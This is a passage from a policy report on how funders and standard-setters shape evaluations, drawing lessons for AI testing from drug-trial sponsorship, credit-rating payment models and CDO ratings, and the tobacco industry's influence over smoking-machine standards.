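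Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, compared commercially funded trials with other trials of similar treatments, using 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses. They calculated a ratio that is 1 when both groups report the same benefit and below 1 when commercially funded trials report a larger one. The ratio was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no difference.

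The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in the underlying studies that looked only at whether a trial had commercial funding, but 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in those that looked at whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial, so trials at high risk of such influence exaggerated benefits by about 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, but they say it needs confirmation.

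These figures conflict with the Cochrane review less than they seem to. Lundh and colleagues counted how often trials had favorable results, whatever their question, while Nejstgaard and colleagues compared trials that asked the same question. If sponsors gain mainly by choosing what to test, the first method should show a clear difference and the second a small one. But the same pattern would appear if sponsors simply chose better drugs, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

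*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) more directly rules out the possibility that sponsors get better results by choosing better drugs to test. It compares psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. The observable features of the trials did not explain the difference, but publication bias was important, because unfavourable results are less likely to be published. The suspicion about doses is therefore less convincing as a general explanation, although it may still be correct for particular trials.

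Companies also point out that regulators decide many of the outcomes that trials measure. A company seeking drug approval must measure what the regulator will accept, and showing noninferiority may be enough. This is a fair defence of the sponsor, but the scope effect then comes from the regulator, whose list of acceptable outcomes shapes trials it doesn't pay for.

### Steering the research agenda

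So far this section has covered trials that somebody had already decided to run, but a funder's risk taxonomy has its largest influence earlier, when people decide what to study. The closest medical evidence is a 2018 scoping review (a broad survey of existing research) by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, which found 36 articles on how companies influence research agendas in medicine, food, tobacco, mining and other fields. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the results.

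Nineteen of the articles compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry prefers to fund work on things it can sell. Medical companies favour drugs and devices, and food companies tend to fund studies of single nutrients instead of whole diets, which lets them market manufactured products that contain the nutrient. Seven articles used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents describe plans to set research agendas that would support the companies' policy positions and protect them in court, and to spread those agendas through conferences and committees. In the other ten articles, researchers described their experience, and those with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses.

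The internal documents are the strongest evidence, because they record what the companies intended. The comparisons of topics are weaker, because a company that wants research on cocoa will look for scientists who already study cocoa, just as the European Commission found an evaluator that already had a virology test. Interviews may miss influences that researchers haven't noticed themselves, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out. The same paper cites conflicting studies on whether commercial ties have skewed academic agendas at all. Some of the critics' studies also share authors. Lisa Bero, for example, worked on the Cochrane review, the statin study and Fabbri's review.

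Coca-Cola's research funding shows what steering can look like. When Fabbri's group examined research funded by food companies, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre owned by Mars disclosed enough for analysis. About 40% of the projects concerned physical activity, and *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* gives the share on highly processed food as 10%. Exercise affects health, and each study may have been accurate, but someone who read them all would learn much more about physical activity than about sugary drinks.

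Tobacco companies wanted to draw attention away from the harm their products did, whereas the risk taxonomies in Google's and Anthropic's published frameworks list severe harms that their own AI models might cause. As with tobacco-funded research, though, excellent work on the listed subjects, such as hacking, can still leave others, such as emotional dependence, almost unstudied.

### Core outcome sets

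In medicine, core outcome sets partly remedy sponsors' control over outcomes. A core outcome set is an agreed list of outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure and report as a minimum. Patients, doctors and researchers usually draw it up together, before any particular sponsor designs a trial. A company can add its own outcomes, but if it leaves out a listed outcome that is inconvenient, readers can see that it is missing.

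The best-known successful core outcome set is for rheumatoid arthritis. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing such sets, reports that specialists established it in 1994, after a 1992 conference. The US drug regulator endorsed it in 1996 and its European counterpart in 1998. *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation* reports that use increased after those endorsements. Almost 70% of trials measured the full set by the end of one study, and 81% did in a later update. The regulators' support probably helped, but use might have grown anyway as more researchers heard of the set.

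Rheumatoid arthritis is unusual in how many of its trials use the core outcome set. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, searched for studies of whether trials had used the sets described in 337 reports. They found such studies for only 17 sets, or 5%. Among these, the share of trials that measured the full set ranged from 82% for rheumatoid arthritis to zero for gout. Hughes, Williamson and Young (2022), in *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators*, interviewed 13 people who lead trials in the UK and found that awareness and understanding of the sets helped uptake, so writing a good set is evidently only a small part of getting people to use it.

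Even when trials use a core outcome set, the sponsor keeps much of its freedom, because the set doesn't determine the dose, the comparison drug or the patients. If the set includes pain, somebody still has to pick a pain scale, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of five AI benchmarks shows how much can change at that step. Like any shared list, a core outcome set can miss outcomes that matter, but it is only a minimum, so researchers can measure more.

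AI evaluators could try something similar for a single risk. A core set for manipulation tests might require developers to report the average change in opinion, the share of people whose views changed drastically, and the share who noticed the attempt, so that developers couldn't report only the most flattering measure.

### Which AI funders resemble a drug company

A developer that pays for tests of its own model is the closest match to a drug company sponsoring a trial. But the drug company wants to show that its product does something, while a developer testing for dangerous abilities is usually reassured when its model can't do much. The developer's test is therefore more like a noninferiority trial, which succeeds by showing that any extra harm is below a set margin. Poor work can help the sponsor of such a trial. If patients in both groups skip their pills, two unequal drugs will look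 alike, and if testers give a model poor tools, a dangerous model will look like a safe one. This makes the 55 successes in 57 company-funded trials a better warning for AI than the Cochrane ratios, even if careful selection of drugs accounts for some of those successes.

The difference in motive also affects who should choose the test's settings. Heres and colleagues suggest that a sponsor could ask its competitor to recommend a dose for the competitor's drug. Similarly, each developer could choose the settings for its own model in a benchmark that ranks rival models on usefulness. But a developer benefits if its model performs badly on a test of dangerous ability, so someone with a reason to find the danger should choose the settings for that test.

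Foundations and governments have no model to sell, so the Cochrane figures are weak evidence about them. Fabbri's review is more relevant, although a foundation's choice of topics reflects its beliefs more than its profits. Governments can distort research as well. According to a review described in ESWI's *How governments influence public health research*, government involvement can lead a project away from normal academic practice.

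Governments can also use regulation to spread their categories, which foundations cannot. Drug regulators seem to have helped spread the arthritis outcomes by endorsing them, without having to pay for the trials. The EU's AI Office pays for tests and enforces the law they relate to. Its categories will probably spread further than those of a foundation with the same budget, since developers have reason to test for whatever the regulator will ask about.

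Industry funds fall in between. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those where industry shared the cost. This might mean that outside funders restrain sponsors, or that they pay for riskier questions. The AI Safety Fund also mixes company and philanthropic money, but its backers paid for new tests, not for a comparison of their own models.

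Public AI benchmarks are easier to repeat than drug trials. Repeating a trial takes new patients and often years, while anyone with access to a model can quickly rerun a public benchmark on it and on its competitors. Outsiders can also change a doubtful scoring rule and see how the results change. They can't do this with private tests, such as the tools the Commission has ordered, and rerunning a benchmark can't reveal a risk that it leaves out.

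Medicine is ahead of AI evaluation in disclosure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for reporting randomised trials, asks authors to state exactly what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. It says this helps readers judge, for example, whether the comparison treatment and the choice of patients were appropriate. An AI evaluator could report who chose the risk, the scenarios, the model's settings and the threshold. With a few hundred such reports, researchers could begin to make the comparisons for AI that Lundh and colleagues made for drugs.

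## Credit ratings: models and natural experiments on who pays

A credit rating is a grade that expresses an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P, one of the largest agencies, uses a scale from AAA, for debt it considers almost riskless, down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and lower grades to D, for default. Debt rated below BBB− is called "speculative", or junk. Many rules for banks, insurers and pension funds refer to these grades, so a rating can affect who may buy a bond as well as how much interest the borrower pays.

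John Moody published the first letter grades for company debt in a 1909 book on railroad bonds. Public information largely explained his grades, but *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) finds that yields rose on bonds he graded lower than their market prices implied. Investors paid for ratings for decades. Moody's began charging issuers (the borrowers who sell the bonds) in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One common explanation for this move to issuer-pays is that investors could easily share ratings with people who hadn't paid for them. The change lets researchers compare ratings of the same bond under two payment arrangements, which is rarely possible with drug trials.

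### What a rating methodology contains

Rating agencies publish much of their method. S&P rates companies by combining a judgement of business risk, such as how competitive the industry is, with a measurement of financial risk. *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings* (Huang, Ozel and Wang, 2025) describes the two core ratios behind that measurement. The first is debt divided by earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The second is cash from operations, after interest and tax, divided by debt. S&P uses these ratios to help place the company in a risk category, from "minimal" to "highly leveraged".

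Since the 2008 financial crisis, S&P has also published thresholds for individual companies. For example, it might warn that it could downgrade a company if its debt rises above four times its earnings. The share of reports containing a threshold for a core ratio rose from 9% in 2007 to 70% in 2012. The result looks rather like an AI developer's safety framework, with categories, measures and thresholds, except that the rater writes it and the rated company pays.

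### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp showed that published ratings can be too high on average even if every agency is honest. In their model, this can happen simply because an issuer can see several ratings and publish the one it likes best, which is called ratings shopping.

Suppose three agencies rate a bond of true quality *q*. Agency *i* reports *q* + *e*ᵢ, where the errors *e*ᵢ are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No agency is biased. But if the issuer publishes only the highest rating, the average error in what investors see is the expected value of the largest of three such errors:

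E[max(*e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃)] = 3 / (2√π) ≈ 0.85

The published rating therefore overstates quality by 0.85 standard deviations on average. It is too low only if all three agencies underestimate quality, which happens one time in eight.

Shopping for ratings is more rewarding when a security is complex. Agencies largely agree about a simple bond, so the best of three ratings is hardly better than the others, but they disagree much more about a complex security. The table compares a simple bond, whose rating errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 notches, with a complex one, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 notches. A notch is one step on the full rating scale, such as from AA to AA−.

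| Ratings the issuer sees | Average overstatement, in standard deviations | Simple bond, in notches | Complex security, in notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 2.33 |

If two extra ratings cost as much as half a notch is worth, shopping is profitable for the complex security but not for the simple bond. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain the timing of the ratings inflation that preceded the 2008 crisis. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s without an obvious upward bias, perhaps because they had little to gain from shopping until securities became complex enough. The table also shows why more competition can worsen inflation, since each new agency gives the issuer another chance of an error in its favor.

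Investors who knew that the issuer had seen three ratings could subtract 0.85 standard deviations from the published one. They are misled only if they take the published rating at face value or don't know how many others the issuer saw.

### When only Moody's charged issuers

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created a natural experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings. After S&P switched in July 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the economy or in bond quality can't easily explain this, because it should have affected Moody's ratings of those bonds too.

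S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the higher ratings cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised ratings only for bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring it higher fees or because their credit quality was lower and their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

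This comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not whether its ratings became more or less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) argues that the new ratings were more accurate. After the switch, issuer-paid agencies predicted defaults more accurately and earlier relative to investor-paid ones, and their more optimistic ratings tended to precede higher profits. Bonsall suggests this is because a contract with the agency encourages the issuer to share unpublished information.

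Both explanations could be partly right. Private information probably matters most for weaker companies, so the rise among lower-quality bonds fits either explanation. The link with fees fits a conflict of interest better, unless the issuers that paid most also disclosed most. AI developers and their evaluators face a similar trade-off, since the company with the strongest interest in the result also controls access to its unreleased models.

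### A rival that investors pay

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality…*, studied what happened when Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate companies that S&P already covered. Egan-Jones added companies at different times, so Xia could compare S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started rating it. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest, the sample had 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011.

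Xia estimated each company's chance of default with a standard financial model, then measured how closely S&P's ratings followed that estimate. The ratings became three times more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones arrived. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades over a three-day window, which suggests that the downgrades contained more news. The reaction to upgrades was not statistically significant.

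Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and might have picked some because investors were already worried about them, which could itself have put pressure on S&P. Xia used three further methods to test for cause and found that S&P seemed to respond only where Egan-Jones gave a lower rating, so S&P was not simply copying its rival. Xia attributes the response to S&P's fear that its reputation would suffer if somebody else reported bad news first. Companies may have felt similar pressure. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, finds that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

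Earlier research found almost the opposite when Fitch, which issuers pay, became a stronger competitor. S&P's and Moody's ratings became less informative and more favorable to issuers. A new evaluator can therefore improve or weaken the existing ones, depending on who pays it.

### Securities designed around a rating model

The worst failures of the 2008 crisis involved structured finance, in which a bank pools loans and sells claims on them. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) buys such a pool and raises the money in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, which makes the top one much safer than the average loan. Octagon Investment Partners V, a $300 million CDO from 2003, sold $236 million of AAA securities against a pool with an average rating of BB−. Losses had to exceed about 21% of the pool before they reached the AAA investors.

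Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, explain how S&P decided whether a cushion was large enough:

1. S&P assigned each loan a probability of default, mainly from its rating and maturity.
2. It assumed how far defaults would occur together. From late 2005, the correlation was 0.15 for companies in the same sector and 0.05 for others.
3. It simulated the pool many times to estimate the distribution of defaults.
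4. It found the default rate that the pool had no more chance of exceeding than a bond with the target rating had of defaulting. For a seven-year AAA bond, that chance was 0.14%.
5. The bank then tested whether the tranche could still pay investors in full at that default rate.

The typical AAA tranche had to survive defaults on 41% of the pool. Such a calculation depends heavily on the second step. For a very large pool of similar loans, a standard formula gives the chance that the share in default exceeds *x*:

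P = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − *ρ*) × Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √*ρ*]

Here *p* is each loan's chance of default, *ρ* is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If *p* is 20% and *ρ* is 0.05, defaults have a 0.14% chance of exceeding 43% of the pool, so a tranche that can withstand that level of defaults qualifies as AAA. If the true correlation is 0.15, the chance is about 4%, which would make the same tranche BBB. An error in the correlation that looks small in the methodology can therefore remove most of the safety that an AAA rating implies.

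Benmelech and Dlugosz collected data on 531 CDOs backed by company loans, with 3,912 tranches in total. Tranches rated AAA raised about 71% of the money, although the average loan was rated around B+. Four combinations of tranche ratings accounted for 63% of the deals, and the rules on what the pools could contain hardly varied.

S&P gave its rating software to the banks that arranged the securities it rated. One output, "excess collateral", was the amount a bank could remove from the pool and still get the rating it wanted. Banks could therefore design a security with no more collateral than the rating required. Benmelech (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, describes the agencies as possible "architects and creators of new securities", and points out that a mistake in their models would have affected every deal built this way.

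The evidence for this explanation is partly circumstantial. Banks may also have copied a design that investors already liked, because a familiar structure takes less time to check. When Benmelech and Dlugosz wrote, CDOs backed by company loans had fared much better than those backed by mortgage securities. Uniformity isn't evidence of a mistake, although it would spread one widely.

### Adjustments beyond the model

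A deal could also reach a large AAA tranche without being fitted to the model. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used data from one of the leading agencies to compare, for each of 916 CDOs, the share that the agency's model would support at AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA.

In the 2009 version of the study, Griffin and Tang found that the agency had raised the AAA share in 84% of cases. The average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points of the deal. The fifth of CDOs with the weakest model results should have had an AAA share of 42.6%, but adjustments raised it to 69.4%. The fifth with the strongest results had an AAA share of 85.3% and received essentially no adjustment. The manager's experience and protections such as insurance did not explain the pattern.

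CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. In addition, 91.2% of the CDOs that the agency rated AAA before April 2007 met only its AA standard for default risk. Given both the adjustments and the lower standard, the average AAA tranche had the protection appropriate to BBB.

The adjustments help explain why AAA tranches were so similar in size even when the underlying deals differed. When a published method gives an inconvenient result, staff can use judgement to move it closer to what clients expect. Checking an evaluator's independence therefore requires the model's output and the final verdict as well as the published method.

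Researchers disagree about how much of this was ratings shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that mortgage-related and similar CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded within a year, as expected if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches rated by both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than those rated by only one. They also found evidence of catering, in which agencies compete by becoming more generous: an agency tended to adjust its ratings upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, ratings can be inflated even when agencies rate honestly, but some catering seems to have occurred in the CDO market.

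### When a known threshold improves the thing rated

Companies also respond to S&P's published thresholds, sometimes in useful ways. Huang and colleagues studied 1,331 American companies from 2008 to 2020. The companies' ratios changed abruptly around their own thresholds but not around artificial thresholds based on similar companies, which suggests that they tried to stay on the right side of their own. Companies closer to a threshold later issued less debt, kept more equity and improved their sales growth and profit margins.

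S&P downgraded a company or worsened its outlook within a year after about 32% of threshold breaches, compared with a usual rate of 18%, so a breach matters but doesn't automatically cause a downgrade. S&P also set looser thresholds where its conflicts of interest were greater, so the thresholds may partly reflect who pays.

A company that reduces its debt to satisfy S&P becomes safer, because heavy debt is one of the things that make companies default. But a bank that removes "excess" collateral from a CDO makes it less safe without changing its rating. The difference is whether improving the score requires improving what the score is meant to measure. An AI developer that knows a test's categories and scoring rule could likewise make its model safer, or train it to avoid the particular answers that lose points. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train to the test, but also gives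 the developer less guidance on what to fix.

### The case for issuer-pays

A practical advantage of issuer-pays is that everyone can see the ratings for free, including small investors who could never afford a subscription. The agency also has a reputation to protect, since investors will eventually ignore its ratings if the bonds it rates AAA keep defaulting.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ones. Its evidence includes mortgage securities and CDOs from the financial crisis, among which higher-rated tranches defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones. But a correct ranking is weak evidence that each grade reflected the right level of risk. If 5% of AAA securities default, 10% of AA and 20% of A, the ranking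 is correct but the AAA grade is badly misleading. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and nearly a third of them had been AAA. The level of risk matters to pension funds that may buy only highly rated debt, and to an AI developer that uses a fixed risk threshold to decide whether to release a model.

Investor-paid ratings have problems too. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model consistently gave stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, whereas Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors may want such upgrades because they can then earn more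 interest while still satisfying rules about the ratings of the bonds they hold.

*The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies. It finds that investor-paid ratings are more accurate but can't dominate, partly because other investors benefit without paying. Producing a second set of ratings can even leave society worse off, since it duplicates work. Xia's results suggest that the duplication has some value, because the rival agency improved S&P's ratings as well as supplying its own.

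### The proposed assignment board

After the crisis, Senator Al Franken proposed that issuers of structured products should keep paying for ratings but no longer choose the agency. A board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, would assign an agency for the initial rating. The Senate supported the idea, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to study it first.

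The SEC reported in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it considered three possibilities:

- an assignment system like Franken's;
- changes to an existing programme, under which agencies that the issuer hasn't hired can see the information given to the one it has;
- other ways of paying agencies that would reward accuracy.

The report recommended only a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the findings. The SEC held one in 2013, but no assignment board followed. The Progressive Policy Institute notes that, before the pandemic, two of the SEC's advisory committees were examining how rating agencies are paid.

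In the shopping model, requiring an issuer to publish the rating of one honest, randomly assigned agency reduces the average overstatement from 0.85 standard deviations to zero. Assignment would also weaken the motive for catering, because a generous agency would win no extra clients. But banks could still design securities around a known rating model, and an error shared by all the agencies would remain whichever one the board chose. An agency with guaranteed work might also put less effort into improving its methods, unless the board gave more work to agencies with better records.

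### Choosing a method or supplying the categories

An issuer chooses among rating agencies that already have grades and methods. It can change the security or look for a more lenient agency, but it doesn't normally define AAA. A funder of AI evaluations often supplies the categories and sometimes helps write the scenarios and thresholds, as the European Commission does under its tender. Developers that hire their own auditors can shop around as issuers do, but a foundation that commissions one new benchmark has no finished results to choose among.

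Shared categories should make it less profitable to shop for a favorable evaluation, because evaluators who follow the same instructions disagree less. They also make it less useful to have several evaluators, because averaging their results doesn't remove a mistake they all share, such as a bad definition.

| Share of error variance in common | Average overstatement if the client publishes the best of three | Standard deviation of the error if somebody averages all three |
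|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

When evaluators all make the same errors, the client gains nothing by shopping among them, and the public learns nothing from additional evaluators. Independent methods are therefore most valuable when evaluators publish every result, and most open to abuse when the client chooses which result to release.

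AI evaluation also lacks the shared standard of accuracy that made Egan-Jones a threat to S&P. Both agencies predicted default, and investors could eventually see which companies defaulted. Two AI evaluators that define manipulation differently can get different results without either being wrong, and the rarest harms on a funder's list may never occur often enough to show whose test was better.

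## Standards bodies: case histories of who defines the test

A technical standard is a written specification that many organisations agree to follow, such as the dimensions of a bank card or a way of measuring lead in water. When a standard describes a test, the people who write it can decide what a whole industry measures without paying any evaluators. Unlike a funder's call for proposals, a draft standard needs approval from a committee where other people can object.

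### How a voluntary method becomes the required one

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country. Its technical committees write the standards. Experts from companies, universities, governments and consumer groups can join a committee through their national body, and some international organisations take part directly. According to *Normative Approaches for Oral Health*, a review of dental standards, working groups should include experts from different backgrounds so that no single interest dominates. Committees work by consensus, meaning that no important party maintains a serious objection. A standard then needs a 75% majority among the national bodies.

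ISO doesn't pay the experts on its committees. Their employers usually cover their time and travel, which a company that sells the product can afford more easily than a charity that worries about its safety. A company can therefore gain a lot of influence by sending people every year, even if the committee never turns a critic away.

An ISO standard is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a big customer requires it. The EU's tobacco directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke and names the ISO methods for measuring them. The EU also has harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2026) describe as forming part of EU law. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, so it has little reason to prove compliance another way. Outsiders have often had to pay to read standards, and the legal scholar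 Michael Veale told Euronews (2024) that the full set behind one law can cost hundreds of euros.

An AI benchmark can become a standard without a committee. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test for toxic language. It relies on an automatic scorer called Perspective, so researchers who adopted the test also adopted Perspective's definition of toxicity, despite its known biases.

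### The smoking machine

In March 1966, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, told cigarette manufacturers that they could state tar and nicotine figures if those figures came from the Cambridge Filter Method. In this test, a machine smokes the cigarette down to a fixed length, taking a two-second, 35 ml puff every minute. No test at the time could reproduce how people smoke, but the FTC wanted a uniform way to compare brands, as it explained in the Federal Register (2008).

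When the smoke is weak, smokers take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs until they get the nicotine they need. Manufacturers also put tiny holes in the paper around the filter. Air entering through these holes dilutes the smoke that reaches the testing machine, but smokers cover many of them with their lips and fingers.

ISO published a more intense method for machine-smoking cigarettes in 2018. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* used both this method and the earlier, less intense one, and gives the settings for each.

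| Setting | Standard ISO method | ISO Intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Smoke drawn per minute | 35 ml | 110 ml |
| Filter vents | Open | Fully blocked |

British American Tobacco sold Barclay as an "ultra-light" cigarette with 1 mg of tar. Blocking the air channels in its filter raised that to 5 mg. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that when Dutch government tests covered cigarettes' filter vents, tar levels were up to 26 times the official figure.

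Filter vents remain an important way for manufacturers to meet the EU's limit of 10 mg of tar. In *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs*, Polston, Quah and colleagues (2025) matched French smokers to their usual brands. The cigarettes averaged 9.1 mg of tar in machine tests, just under the limit, and those with more ventilation tended to have lower readings (a correlation of −0.42).

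Smokers' exposure did not fall as much as the scores did. Polston and colleagues cite American survey data from 2007 to 2012 in which levels of cotinine, a sign of nicotine intake, did not differ between smokers of high-tar and low-tar brands. In 2001, an expert panel for the US National Cancer Institute found no evidence that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (Baker, 2014), a rebuttal in a tobacco-research journal, maintains that smokers who switch to low-tar brands compensate only partly, at least in the short term, and so take in somewhat less.

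The test was a fair measure of what it was built to measure, the tar a cigarette yields under fixed conditions. The FTC said in 1967 that the figures did not show what a smoker inhales. But health officials also believed that less tar meant less harm, and Baker points out that many public health scientists had called for low-tar cigarettes since the 1950s. Tobacco companies benefited from the confusion between the score and the construct, but they were not its only source.

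### Who controlled the method

Critics have blamed the method on CORESTA, a research organisation dominated by tobacco companies. Baker replies that a government agency specified the first standard and that CORESTA published its similar method only in 1969. *A proposed cigarette emissions topography protocol reflecting smokers’ natural environment use behavior* also traces the ISO method to the FTC. The industry therefore probably didn't invent the basic test, but it had much more control over the later versions.

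The evidence comes from internal company documents that American lawsuits forced companies to release. At a 1995 meeting of ISO's tobacco committee, only seven of the 52 people present said they represented their national standards body, and another two came from the committee's secretariat. A Philip Morris employee estimated in 1993 that the industry made up about 80% of the committee. The employee advised finishing the technical work inside CORESTA and then getting ISO's endorsement. When government laboratories asked for a larger role in 1996, CORESTA's minutes recorded a proposal to invite them to help validate methods that CORESTA had already settled.

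The details of a test method can decide whether a product meets a limit. Philip Morris learned in the late 1980s that Europe would limit tar to 15 mg, and Marlboro was at about 15.5 mg. Countries used slightly different versions of the machine test, so the company assembled a team covering 23 markets to harmonise them. Under the new ISO method, Marlboro measured about 14.5 mg, although the cigarette itself had never changed, according to a 1993 company memo.

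The case for harmonisation was respectable. Baker says that national differences in the procedure had shifted tar results by about 10%, and that CORESTA compared many laboratories' results before ISO adopted the common method in 1991. A drop of 1 mg from 15.5 mg is well within that range. Philip Morris could therefore support a technically reasonable change that also put its best-known brand under the limit.

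Competitors did sometimes expose each other's advantages on the test. Philip Morris objected that the standard machine gave Barclay an unfairly low score, and argued about it with British American Tobacco at ISO meetings from 1985 to 1988. British American Tobacco answered that every ventilated cigarette gives a person more smoke than it gives the machine. In 1989 the companies agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for Barclay's type of filter and leave the measurement of conventional filters alone. This corrected Barclay's advantage, but both companies still benefited from a test that understated how much smoke people got from their other ventilated cigarettes.

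### Why the test lasted

The FTC proposed changes to its method in 1997. Cigarette companies wanted to keep the existing method, while public health agencies asked for a delay so that scientists could review the whole system. The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in 2008, after 27 of 36 public comments supported the move. All four major American manufacturers opposed the withdrawal, arguing that consumers needed a single method for comparing brands. Philip Morris warned of a new "tar derby" in which each company would choose its own way to measure.

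Canada required results from more intense smoking conditions as well as the usual ones. This narrows the gap between machine smoking and human smoking but does not remove it. *Mandated lowering of toxicants in cigarette smoke*, which describes a proposal by a World Health Organization group, says that intense settings raise the yields and reduce the differences between brands, but still produce a ranking of brands. The group wanted regulators to stop relying on yields per cigarette.

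EU law still requires the old method. In 2018, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the national product safety authority to enforce the tar limit using a method that reflects real smoking. The authority refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its first ruling on the case, summarised in its *Filter cigarettes* (2022), that the directive requires the ISO methods. It added that the industry's part in writing those methods was not enough to make the directive invalid. It also held that it could not consider the foundation's studies when judging validity, because they were newer than the directive.

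The EU had never published the ISO texts in its official journal, so they bound manufacturers but not the public. Where the ISO methods did not apply, the Court said, a suitable method should measure what a cigarette releases when someone smokes it as intended, in the light of current science. That wording fixes what must be measured while allowing the method to improve. A Rotterdam court then sided with the foundation because smokers "largely close these holes with their fingers and lips", as quoted in NL Times' *Cigarette sales do not comply with Dutch law* (2022).

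In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the public must have free access to standards like these, but that the foundation couldn't use another method to get cigarettes withdrawn because it had in fact been able to read the standards (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). By then ISO had offered a test with blocked vents for eight years, but the law still named the old test.

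### The Frontier Model Forum's proposals to NIST

AI developers have also begun to take part in standards work. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, described its members' practices in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). According to the report, their safety frameworks typically focus on a narrow group of severe and irreversible risks. The report explains how members decide which risks to include and where to set thresholds, and leaves evaluation methods to companion reports.

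Three months later, the Forum had a chance to carry those practices into a standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published an outline for a standard on testing AI and asked for comments. In its reply of 12 September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum made several requests:

- NIST should add an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, drawing on the Forum's four technical reports "and similar emerging practices".
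- It should explain how to measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.
- It should set out how evaluators bring in experts on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity.
- It should feed the draft into the ISO subcommittee on AI, so that the guidance could become international.

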